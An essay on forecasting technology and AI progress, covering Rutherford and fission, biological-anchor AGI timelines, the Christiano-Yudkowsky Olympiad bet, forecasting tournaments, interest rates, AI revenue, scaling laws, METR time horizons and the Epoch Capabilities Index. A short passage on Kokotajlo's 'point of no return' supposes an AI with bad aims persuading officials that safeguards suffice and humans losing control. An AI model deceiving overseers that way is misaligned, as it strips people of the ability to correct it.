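On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". He knew the relevant experiments well. In 1932, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, who worked in his laboratory, had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts (physicists' unit for the energy of single particles), while the proton that caused it carried about half a million. But nuclei are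 tiny and repel protons, so only about one proton in a hundred million split anything. As a share of the energy in the beam, the energy that came out was roughly

17 ÷ (0.5 × 100,000,000) ≈ 0.0000003

This is still a good argument against getting power from a proton beam. Rutherford went wrong by treating the reactions he knew as a guide to all possible ones.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in the newspaper and looked for a way around its objection. Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the reaction would need no beam. After 80 doublings, one neutron would have become about 10²⁴, nearly the number of nuclei in half a kilogram of uranium. Szilard also saw that the reaction would die out in a small lump because too many neutrons would escape through its surface,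 so there had to be a minimum amount, or critical mass. He applied for a patent in 1934.

Szilard worked all this out without knowing whether a suitable element existed, so he couldn't say how much of it a bomb would need or how powerful the bomb would be. He suspected beryllium and later tested indium, and neither worked. On 21 December 1938, he wrote to the Admiralty, which was keeping his patent secret, that there was no longer much point in maintaining the patent. That same week in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were finishing a paper on the barium they had found in uranium after bombarding it with neutrons. When Szilard heard the news in January, he asked the Admiralty to ignore his letter.

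Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch realised that the uranium nucleus had split in two. The fragments together weigh about a fifth of a proton's mass less than the original nucleus, a difference equivalent to about 200 million electronvolts of energy. A kilogram of uranium contains about 2.6 × 10²⁴ nuclei, so splitting all of them would release as much energy as 20,000 tons of TNT. This calculation was impossible before the discovery, but any physicist could do it within weeks afterward. By the spring of 1939, experimenters had found that each split releases more than two neutrons on average.

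A bomb still looked impractical. Over 99% of natural uranium is uranium-238, which mostly absorbs neutrons without splitting, and estimates of the critical mass ran to tons. In August 1939, Albert Einstein told President Roosevelt, in a letter Szilard had helped write, that a bomb might be too heavy for an aeroplane and have to be carried by ship.

Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Birmingham in March 1940, asked how much *pure* uranium-235, the rare isotope that splits easily, a bomb would need. They began with how far a neutron travels through the metal before it hits a nucleus. They assumed a density of 15 grams per cubic centimetre, or 3.8 × 10²² nuclei, and guessed that each nucleus presents a target of 10⁻²³ square centimetres:

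1 ÷ (3.8 × 10²² × 10⁻²³) ≈ 2.6 centimetres

A formula Peierls had published earlier gave a critical radius of about 0.8 times this distance, or 2.1 centimetres. A sphere of that size weighs about 600 grams.

The true figure for a bare sphere is about 50 kilograms. A nucleus is only about an eighth as large a target for splitting as Frisch and Peierls had guessed, and the critical mass depends on the cube of the distance a neutron travels, so this error alone would have made their answer 500 times too small. Other errors partly cancelled it. The metal is denser than they assumed, and neutrons stay inside it longer because they also bounce off nuclei without splitting them. The method they proposed for separating the isotope doesn't work with uranium gas. They predicted an explosion equal to about 1,000 tons of dynamite, but the Hiroshima bomb, with 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, produced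 one equal to about 15,000 tons.

Even so, their memorandum was a very good forecast. They concluded that an aeroplane could carry a bomb able to destroy the centre of a city, and that radiation from the bomb would kill people long after the explosion. The British government set up a committee to study the possibility. But the calculation in the memorandum depended on the earlier discovery of fission, and it did not predict when anyone would have a bomb.

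Some people had guessed at the scale of atomic energy much earlier. By 1903 physicists knew that radium gives off far more energy over time than any chemical fuel. H. G. Wells used this in a 1914 novel, in which a scientist learns to release atomic energy in 1933 and countries fight with atomic bombs in 1956. His date for the bomb was eleven years too late, and he knew nothing about neutrons. Novelists predict many things, so one good date is weak evidence of foresight, but his guess about scale relied on measurements of radium and was much better than Rutherford's opinion in 1933.

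### Being wrong about what is possible and about when

In a 1908 speech, Wilbur Wright admitted that he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew little more than two years after that prediction.

Wright never doubted that flight was physically possible. He made the remark after a discouraging summer when the brothers' new glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated from published tables. That autumn they built a wind tunnel, tested about 200 wing shapes and found out what was wrong with the tables. Hardly anyone knew more about the problem in 1901, but Wright had no way of knowing that a few months of measurements would solve so much of it.

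The physicist Homi Bhabha made the opposite error about nuclear fusion when he predicted in 1955 that people would learn to control fusion energy within two decades. He was right that fusion can release energy, but more than seventy years later no power station uses it.

Judging whether a technology is possible requires knowing what the laws of nature allow, but predicting when it will arrive also requires knowing how hard the unsolved problems are and how much money and effort people will put into them, which can't be worked out from physics. We can't tell from these famous cases how often experts misjudge possibility or timing, because people remember Rutherford and Wright mainly for having been wrong.

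### Counting a brain's computations

People have general intelligence, so technical forecasters of AI don't have to prove it is possible and have mostly tried to predict when AI will reach it. In the best-known method, "biological anchors", the forecaster estimates how much computation a brain or evolution used, then predicts when AI developers will be able to afford that much.

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a humanlike computer would need to do about 10 trillion calculations a second. He predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would reach this speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. The personal hardware arrived years earlier than he predicted, since a graphics card that cost about $700 in 2017 could do 11 trillion calculations a second, but nobody had software that made it think like a person.

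*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky 2021) used Moravec as an example of how this method fails. Christiano objected in the comments that 2010 was Moravec's date for the supercomputer, and that Moravec seemed to expect the great effects of AI between 2010 and 2030. Another reader cited a passage that points to 2028 for human-level machines. If they are right, it is too early to say that Moravec was wrong.

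Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy estimated the computation needed to train an AI, which is usually far more than it takes to run one for a second. One of her reference points, or "anchors", was the computation a human brain does in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. At 10¹⁵ calculations a second, this comes to about 10²⁴, only about ten times the computation used to train GPT-3, the most advanced language model of the time. Another anchor, the computation done by the nervous systems of every animal in evolutionary history, is more than a quadrillion times larger.

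Between these extremes she put neural networks of roughly brain size, trained with the methods of 2020. How much computation such a network needs depends on how long it must work on a task before it can find out whether it did well:

training computation = calculations per second × seconds per attempt × number of attempts

If the number of attempts is the same, one-hour tasks need 3,600 times as much computation as one-second tasks. Cotra gave each anchor a weight and compared the result with a forecast of what developers could afford:

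effective computation = spending × computation per dollar × efficiency of algorithms

Her median date for "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, was about 2052. She reasoned from how brains and neural networks work, but her date also depended on extending three growth curves.

### Does an unknown method make the estimate useless?

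Yudkowsky objected that the amount of computation AGI needs depends on the method, which nobody had discovered yet. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but he argued that nobody should have predicted AGI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts, because computers and brains use power too differently. He thought the same of how they use calculations. He also doubted that existing methods could produce AGI, and suspected that a brain-sized version of GPT-3 would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level.

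He was also suspicious of Cotra's date because it fit a half-joking rule, named after the writer Charles Platt, that forecasters always put human-level AI about thirty years away.

Karnofsky replied that her estimate is most useful as a soft upper limit. If developers can afford a brute-force method by 2052, they will probably have transformative AI by then, or earlier if somebody finds a cheaper method first. This is a good answer if the brute-force method works. Yudkowsky thought it probably wouldn't, while Karnofsky thought something fairly similar probably would, so they still disagreed about the technology. Karnofsky also thought Platt's rule fitted the old forecasts less well than Yudkowsky claimed, and that it may have been sensible anyway to forecast transformative AI in "a few decades" during the last few decades.

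Shulman defended the emphasis on computation by noting that the computing power available to AI researchers had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of researchers had grown by only a few. If progress depends on both, most of the change has probably come from computing power. Another reader, Vanessa Kosoy, doubted that more computing power could ever have made an old program equal to a new one. She asked whether chatbots in the style of Eliza, a simple program from the 1960s, could at any scale compete with GPT-3.

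Christiano described a test with chess programs that partly supports both him and Yudkowsky. With newer software, someone could have won the 1995 computer championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power. With newer hardware, someone could have won it for less than a thousandth of what the winner spent on computing, so hardware mattered more for reaching the 1995 standard. But reaching the modern standard required new software, because the old software can't do it on any realistic amount of hardware. No program had reached AGI in 2020, so the comparison at the modern standard is more relevant, and it favors Yudkowsky.

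### The input that went wrong

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares the forecast with what had happened by 2026. It relies on John Crox, who in 2025 checked Tom Davidson's updated version of the model against data from the research group Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had been fairly accurate about spending and the price of computation, even though they made their forecasts before most of the boom in data centres. But they expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual gain was about 200%. Overall, effective computation grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold they expected.

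Alexander describes the task as crossing about twelve orders of magnitude. At a constant rate of growth, that takes

12 ÷ log₁₀(3.6) ≈ 22 years, or 12 ÷ log₁₀(10.7) ≈ 12 years

Correcting only the figure for algorithms would reduce the 22 years to about 13. Choosing between one-second and one-hour tasks, a factor of 3,600, changes the date by only about six years at the slower growth rate and three and a half at the faster one. The growth rate mattered more than the strange anchors, which critics had spent a lot of time on.

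Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a 2020 study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match the 2012 network AlexNet had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly practise on a task that no system can do yet. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements. So even the study's rate would have been too low, and she increased the error by assuming a slower one.

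She had said that she spent the least time on this part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist quoted that admission and warned that such an elaborate model might depend on one or two rough guesses. He worried mainly about the price of computer chips, which turned out not to be the problem.

With Epoch's figures, Davidson's model predicts AGI in 2030. Alexander counts this in the method's favour because it matches what many people now expect. But nobody has built AGI, so he is comparing an old forecast with newer ones that may also be wrong. His criticism of Cotra's range of uncertainty is better supported. She put the chance of AGI arriving by today's median forecast date at less than 10%, partly because she had treated the growth rates as fixed numbers.

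Yudkowsky seems to have done better than Cotra on timing, but Cotra was better on what existing methods could do. He expected a discovery that would make her whole calculation irrelevant, and Alexander finds no change of that size so far. The methods of 2020 have taken developers much further than Yudkowsky suspected they would. Developers have also added new kinds of training and let models reason for longer, though, so nobody has tested his exact claim about a larger GPT-3. He was right that 2052 looked too late. He had argued that AGI would come sooner, either because deep learning worked quickly or because somebody replaced it.

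### Hanson and Yudkowsky fifteen years later

The 2008 debate contains a number of smaller predictions that have since become testable. About fifteen years later, a reviewer went through the roughly 700 pages of blog posts, transcripts and essays and asked whose followers would have been more surprised by what happened. Five predictions seemed clear enough to judge:

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Reviewer's choice |
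|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge database of facts entered by hand, a promising route to AI? | Yes | Almost no chance | Yudkowsky |
| Will simulated brains or other AI come first? | Simulated brains, slightly more likely | Other AI | Yudkowsky, by a little |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | Yes, as designs become standard | No | Hanson |
| Will improvements to one system help others? | Yes | Mostly not | Hanson |
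| Does progress depend heavily on computing power? | Yes | Much less than on algorithms | Hanson |

The reviewer thought Hanson had done a little better. Two other questions seemed too unclear to score. One was how much AI needs accumulated human knowledge. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without studying human games, as Yudkowsky's view would suggest, but language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing. The other was whether progress comes from a few great insights or many small ones.

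Readers disputed several of the verdicts. The reviewer had sided with Hanson on the question about sharing, because researchers can adapt a language model to handle images, or average two related networks and get a working one. One reader sided with Yudkowsky instead, because companies mostly train each new system from scratch. Another thought the reviewer had been too kind to Hanson, whose enthusiasm for Cyc suggests that he would have expected large neural networks to fail without a lot of hand-built knowledge.

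The argument about computing power was harder to settle. In 2008, Yudkowsky guessed that a roughly human-level mind could run on a desktop computer of that year, or perhaps even one from 1996. The reviewer counted this against him because nearly all later progress used vastly more computing power. One reader answered that researchers in 2008 would have benefited more from a few modern papers than from modern chips. Another pointed out that training a system takes much more computation than running it, and that a laptop can run a modest language model. The reviewer replied that such models are much weaker than the large ones and can't keep learning.

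Yudkowsky's claim was about what a desktop can do in principle, and nobody can refute it without knowing the best possible algorithm. But anyone who had relied on it to predict how AI would develop after 2008 would have wrongly expected small groups with clever ideas to beat large groups with many chips.

In both of his correct predictions about sharing, Hanson used a general pattern from economic history, in which a new industry starts with many incompatible designs and then settles on a few. His two failures were bets on particular technologies. This modestly supports his rule that people should rely on ideas they have already tested elsewhere. But three correct predictions out of five is very weak evidence, since someone guessing at random would do at least that well half the time. None of the five tests his forecast of a new growth mode.

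### An Olympiad gold medal

Christiano and Yudkowsky wanted at least one forecast that they could score without an argument about what they had meant. In late 2021 they settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest in which school students solve six very hard problems over two days. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano set out the terms early the next year:

- The question was whether an AI built before the contest could win a gold medal in 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025, under the usual time limits.
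- Christiano put the chance at 8%. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%", and Christiano treated this as 16%.
- Christiano gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years. This usually meant problem 6. It meant problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra.

An existing challenge also required developers to publish the AI's code beforehand. Yudkowsky thought this requirement was an irrelevant obstacle and said his forecast was about whether the technical ability would exist by the end of 2025. Christiano later discussed the difference between "before the 2025 contest" and "by the end of 2025" on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market about the forecast.

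In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the computation took two to three days. Christiano had put the chance of "bronze or silver" at about 20% and had said in advance that neither he nor Yudkowsky should get credit for that result.

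*Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that a new Google DeepMind system scored 35 of 42 points in July 2025. The system read the problems in ordinary English and finished within the time limit, and the contest's graders marked its answers. OpenAI announced the same score for its own system. The prediction market resolved to "yes", and Christiano confirmed the result.

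The forecast about the hardest problem had the opposite outcome. In 2025, both systems solved problems 1 to 5 but failed on problem 6, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in a blog post. Problem 6 was the hardest under Christiano's rule because it was combinatorics. In 2024, DeepMind's systems solved problem 6, but it was algebra that year. The combinatorics problem was problem 3, so it counted as the hardest, and they failed to solve it. Yudkowsky never gave a probability for this forecast, so it can't be used to compare him with Christiano.

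One gold medal is limited evidence about whom to trust. Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold twice the probability Christiano had, so somebody who had trusted them equally should now trust Yudkowsky two to one. If no AI had won gold, the same rule would have raised that person's trust in Christiano only from 50% to 52%. Reaching odds of a hundred to one would take about seven independent results like the gold medal. Some readers thought even two to one was too much, because each man had spent little time on the question. Both men had also thought a gold medal unlikely, and one reader who said 30% in advance, on little more than intuition, did better than either of them.

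Christiano said beforehand that an AI winning gold at the Olympiad would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and of a sudden takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. But he didn't think it would be strong evidence about extrapolation in general. There was hardly any trend in AI performance at the Olympiad to extend, and few people had invested in programs that prove theorems, so his argument about crowded fields didn't apply. He and Yudkowsky had looked for a question that would test their main disagreement, but found none that would be settled soon enough.

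Technical arguments about the contest were also less reliable than one correct forecast suggests. A reader who had helped judge a similar competition expected gold to be easier than Christiano thought, because specialised programs could solve most geometry problems and some algebra by brute force. Gold did turn out to be easier, but the 2025 system was a general language model that wrote its proofs in English.

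### Experts against simple rules

The Olympiad question also appeared in a much larger test. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people for predictions about AI, climate technology, weapons and other subjects. Some were experts and others were "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records on earlier questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament* reports the results for the first 38 of 172 questions.

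Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold, and experts gave it 8.6%. Superforecasters also gave an average chance of about 12% to the scores that AI systems later reached on three tests of language models, while experts gave about 30%. Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the experts were closer, so technical knowledge seems to have helped somewhat.

Technical knowledge didn't help with climate technology, where both experts and superforecasters were too optimistic. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, about sixty times the actual amount. Over all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

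Individual experts and superforecasters did no better than two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but still not clearly better than extending the trend. This is the most direct evidence available on whether informed judgement beats extrapolation. However, many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen, which made extrapolation more accurate than it would otherwise have been. Results elsewhere have been similar. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) cites a long study of political forecasting in which experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation.

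Experts have continued to underestimate AI on some tests. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the section had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and earlier models had solved three between them, though no single model had solved more than one. The experts' forecast for 2026 was therefore too low, but only by about three problems.

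For AGI itself, there are no outcomes to compare with the forecasts. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) name the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses. They also describe how quickly experts change their minds. Between a 2022 survey of AI researchers and one a year later, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the median for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116.

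The two dates from the later survey are hard to reconcile. Employers would need some time to adopt machines that were better than people at everything, but the 69 years between the dates is much longer than American factories took to reorganise around electric motors. Sarma and his co-authors also found that rewording a question can move the median by ten to fifteen years, about as much as a year of dramatic progress in AI moved it.

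## Whether other measures give earlier signs than GDP

In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, extending the current trend worked about as well as asking an expert. A forecaster still has to choose which trend to extend, and GDP is an odd choice for AI because steam engines and electric motors took decades to show up in it. Interest rates, AI companies' revenue and scores on tests of AI systems might all react sooner.

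### Kokotajlo's case against GDP

Daniel Kokotajlo thinks GDP is the wrong thing to watch. He cares most about what he calls the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to prevent an AI catastrophe. Better AI would cause both that event and faster growth, so the growth might not come first. He compares using GDP to predict AI to using the Earth's average temperature to predict how much coal and oil people will burn.

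Whether AI speeds up economic growth before it shifts political or military power depends on which abilities it acquires first and how long each takes to have an effect. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace office workers, but a political faction might pay for its advice. Speeding up the whole economy requires designing and testing new machines and building factories, which could take longer than a war. Cortés, for example, conquered Mexico in only about two years. Rival superpowers might also keep their best systems secret and not sell them. An AI with bad aims might only have to persuade officials that the existing safeguards were good enough.

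Kokotajlo doesn't claim that any of this will happen, and he accepts that growth might speed up first. He also describes a case that Christiano's definition misclassifies. Suppose a government builds an AGI that can outmanoeuvre its opponents within months, but it costs $10,000 per hour of thought, so expensive that the economy speeds up only gradually afterwards. Output would double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year, so this would count as a slow takeoff even though people had lost control almost at once.

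Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, Europeans ruled most of the Americas and controlled the oceans, but world output still seemed to follow its ancient trend. Christiano objected that growth was already unusual by then in the countries that mattered. Britain's population grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700, while the world's population grew by about 0.09% and 0.18% a year over the same periods. Kokotajlo answered that the early figures for world output are so erratic that an observer could have dismissed the rise as noise, but he agreed that the example supported his argument less than he had thought.

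Christiano's figures suggest that part of an aggregate can give an earlier sign than the total, but someone in 1600 would have had to know to watch Britain. He still expects growth to speed up before any point of no return, partly because companies can deploy a new AI system much faster than earlier inventors could build factories.

### Interest rates

People who expect a technology to change their lives may save and borrow differently before it arrives. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in a blog post that this makes long-term interest rates a test of whether investors expect transformative AI. If you expect to be much richer in twenty years, an extra dollar is worth more to you now than it will be then, so you want to borrow. If you think AI may kill you, you have little reason to save. Either way, lenders can demand a higher rate. The standard formula is

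real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly risk of extinction + θ × expected growth in consumption

where θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they become richer. With θ = 1, impatience of 1% and growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. If people expect growth of 30%, it is 31%. When the three economists wrote, real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI is probably decades away or the markets are making an enormous mistake.

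The formula assumes that people are sure of what is coming. Suppose instead that investors see a probability p that, within 30 years, they will be either dead or so rich that another dollar hardly matters. A 30-year bond is useful to them only if neither happens, so its price falls to (1 − p) times what it would otherwise be. Its yearly return rises by −ln(1 − p) ÷ 30, which is about 0.35 percentage points if p is 10%, 2.3 points if 50% and 7.7 points if 90%. Long-term real rates in America rose by more than two points between 2021 and 2023, while central banks were fighting inflation, which is close to the rise that a p of 50% would produce. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors are not close to certain of transformative AI, but weak evidence that they think it unlikely.

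The argument also requires interest rates to follow expectations of growth in practice. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, used surveys from many countries and found that rates tend to be higher when people expect more growth. But long-term American bond yields fell on average around the major AI releases of 2023 and 2024. If the theory is right, investors took the releases as a sign that extreme outcomes were less likely than they had thought. They may also have been reacting to something the theory leaves out.

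Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the effect of growth on interest rates depends on what the extra money will buy. If growth only means more of the same food and clothes, a dollar will be worth less to people later. But if AI brings, for example, a $200,000 treatment for ageing, it would make sense to save for it, and saving lowers interest rates. Another reader doubted that people who expect a catastrophe would spend everything. They might plan for the chance that it doesn't happen, as a losing card player plays as if the one card that could save him were still to come.

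*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) gives another reason for interest rates to rise. If the people who are richest when AI arrives will control most of the AI workers, households will compete to build up wealth before then. In his model, this competition raises one-year rates to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without it. Rich countries haven't had such rates recently, so households either don't expect this to happen or don't behave as they do in the model.

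Even a perfect market can reflect only what somebody believes. In 1932 no bond price could have included the effects of nuclear fission, because nobody knew of it yet. If traders learn about AI from its test scores and sales, a forecaster may as well look at those directly.

### Revenue and investment

In 2023, Christiano proposed tracking the annual revenue of general AI systems before growth becomes explosive. If takeoff is slow in his sense, he expected revenue to reach tens of trillions of dollars first. If it is fast, he expected explosive growth to begin at some lower revenue. He didn't know how much lower, so he gave equal probability to each of the six factors of ten between $10 million and $10 trillion. He guessed that revenue would be around $1 billion in 2023 and reach $10 billion two or three years later.

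Revenue has grown much faster than this. OpenAI's revenue had passed $40 billion a year by August 2026, according to The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (2026). Anthropic's was above $65 billion by the end of July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026), which relies on one unnamed person. Both figures are recent sales scaled up to a full year. Together they exceed $100 billion, so revenue has passed four of Christiano's six factors of ten. On his assumptions, the chance of this was one in three if the fast view is right, and it was nearly certain if the slow view is right. Somebody who started with equal confidence in both should now be 75% confident in the slow view.

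Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who expects a fast takeoff, thought Christiano had attributed a prediction to him that he hadn't made. He argued that his belief about AGI didn't imply how much ordinary software would earn, just as the law of conservation of energy doesn't imply how quickly tritium decays. He added that translation alone is said to be a $60 billion industry, so anybody could have foreseen that AI would earn a billion dollars. Christiano replied that a fast takeoff has to begin before ordinary AI has transformed the world, so high enough AI revenue must be evidence against it.

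Christiano is right about that, but the size of the effect depends on which outcomes are likely on the fast view. If Byrnes had always expected ordinary AI to earn about as much as the internet and then level off, $100 billion would not surprise him.

Revenue is also a poor curve to extend. It has grown about a hundredfold in three years, or 4.7-fold a year. At that rate it would reach about $50 trillion in another four years, nearly half of what the world now produces. By then, either AI will have transformed the economy or revenue growth will have slowed, and we can't tell from the sales figures which will happen.

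Investment shows what companies expect to earn. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, mostly on data centres, up 77% from the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). The companies could be wrong about the earnings, as many railway investors were, but a forecaster can still use the spending to estimate roughly how much computation developers will soon have.

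### What more computation buys

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found a remarkably regular relation between computation and how well language models predict text. A language model gives every possible next word a probability. Its prediction error is the average of −ln(probability it gave to the word that really came next). They found that

prediction error = constant × computation^(−0.05)

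as long as the developers also increase the size of the model and the amount of text in the right proportions. Ten times as much computation therefore cuts the error by about 11%. If it was 3.0, the model was typically giving the right word a probability of e^(−3.0), or 5%. With ten times the computation this rises to about 7%.

Relations like this are called scaling laws, and forecasts based on them have been accurate. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computation.

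A developer can't tell from a language model's error whether the next model will be able to write a working program, because the error is an average over all kinds of text and most useful abilities affect only a small part of it. Suppose a model learns to multiply three-digit numbers, and the answers to such problems make up one word in 100,000. Even if its error on those words falls from 5 to 0, the average falls by only 0.00005. For the same reason, a new machine in a small industry barely changes GDP.

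Smooth progress can also produce sudden abilities. A model that gets each step of a 50-step task right 95% of the time completes the whole task about 8% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it about 60% of the time. In one test OpenAI gave GPT-4, the model had to judge whether a bet had been sensible without being misled by how it turned out. Larger models had been getting worse at this, so extending the curve would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 got nearly every question right.

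### METR's time horizon

Two newer measures track abilities directly. METR gives AI agents tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people on the same tasks. It then fits a curve to each model's results, roughly of the form

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^k)

where k describes how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. The horizon is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. If k is 1, it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long. A five-hour horizon doesn't mean that the AI works for five hours, but that the task would take a person that long.

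According to Globaia, the horizon rose from 2 seconds in 2019 to about 17 hours in April 2026. METR considers values above 16 hours less reliable because it has few tasks that long. Estimates below 16 hours are also very uncertain. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was 4.8 hours, with a range from 1.8 to 20 hours.

METR first reported that horizons double every seven months. It also noted, from only six data points, that they might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024. *METR Time Horizons* reports that a 2026 update with more long tasks confirmed the faster pace, and puts it at about tenfold a year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 56 minutes in February 2025. Fourteen months later, doubling every seven months would give a horizon of under 4 hours, while tenfold yearly growth would give about 14 hours. METR measured 17 hours, which is closer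 to the newer trend, but a forecaster in early 2025 would have had to trust six data points more than a six-year record.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI finds that the best models get nearly everything right on most AI tests within one to three years, after which the tests can't distinguish them. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets a longer curve by combining many tests, nearly 40 at its launch, according to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

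The method comes from school examinations, where pupils sit different papers and examiners still want to compare them. It gives every model an ability and every test a difficulty:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

where a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty gets half the marks. If an old model and a middling one both took an easy test, and the middling one and a new one both took a hard test, a computer can place all three on one scale. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

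A point on this scale has no natural meaning. *General capability* compares the scale to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. It also points out that people choose tests with the existing models in mind. If their choice of tests stretched part of the scale, it could turn a straight line into a curve or make an acceleration disappear.

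The index has been a good guide to the near future, though. Epoch AI fitted a line to the scores of record-setting models from September 2024 to June 2026, which had risen 14 points a year. Extended to 3 September 2026, the line gave 165.3, with a 90% range from 162.0 to 170.8. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra that day. It scored 167, according to Epoch's page on the model, so the forecast was within two points without any information about how Astra worked.

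### The acceleration of 2024

The index also shows an acceleration that a forecaster might have hoped to predict. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* analyzes the 17 models that set a new record, out of 149 from December 2021 to December 2025. It tests 5,000 possible dates for a change in the trend and finds that 8 April 2024 fits best. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, which is 85 to 90% faster.

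Around that time, developers began training models to write out a long chain of reasoning steps before answering, rewarding them for reaching correct answers. The first of these models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out on 12 September 2024.

Nobody could have used this index to predict the change, because its scale depends on GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. Even with the index in June 2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet held the record with 130, a forecaster adding 8.3 points a year would have predicted about 139 for August 2025. GPT-5 scored 150, so the forecaster would have missed more than half of the gain. Nothing in the earlier scores suggests that a faster trend was about to start.

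The curve didn't give a clear sign when the new models appeared, either. On Epoch's later fit, the 90% range for the old trend reached almost 138 in mid-September 2024. o1-mini scored 136.6, which was within that range, so it could have been an unusually good model of the old kind. The first record clearly above the range was the full version of o1, which scored 142.7 on 17 December. OpenAI had announced the new training method three months earlier.

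The date of the bend is a poor guide to its cause. The 90% interval for the date runs from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024, ending more than three weeks before the first reasoning model came out. Taken literally, this would rule out the most popular explanation, that reasoning models caused the bend.

The likely reason is that Epoch required the two lines to meet at the bend. Its later analysis fits separate lines for reasoning models and other models. On 12 September 2024, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the other at 132.6, a gap of 4.7 points. The reasoning line rises about 7.8 points a year faster, so the two cross 0.6 years earlier (4.7 ÷ 7.8), in February 2024. If progress really jumped in September and then continued faster, a method that doesn't allow jumps will put the change several months too early. Analysts have to suspect a jump to choose a method that allows one, and the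 obvious reason to suspect one is the release of a new kind of model.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve by fitting each to early data and testing it on later models. Separate lines for reasoning and other models predicted best on three of four measures, with the reasoning line starting with a jump and then rising two to three times as steeply. Fitting these lines required knowing which models had learned to reason, but several curves that didn't use that information predicted nearly as well, including some that speed up gradually. Epoch AI's earlier *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had warned that real accelerations may not begin at a single date.

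Even if reasoning models caused the acceleration, developers made several changes at once. They spent more computation on each answer, used more reinforcement learning (training by reward) and had models write out their steps. Epoch can't separate the effects of these changes with its data. The distinction matters for future progress, because letting a model think for longer might give a large one-time gain, while better training could keep producing gains for years.

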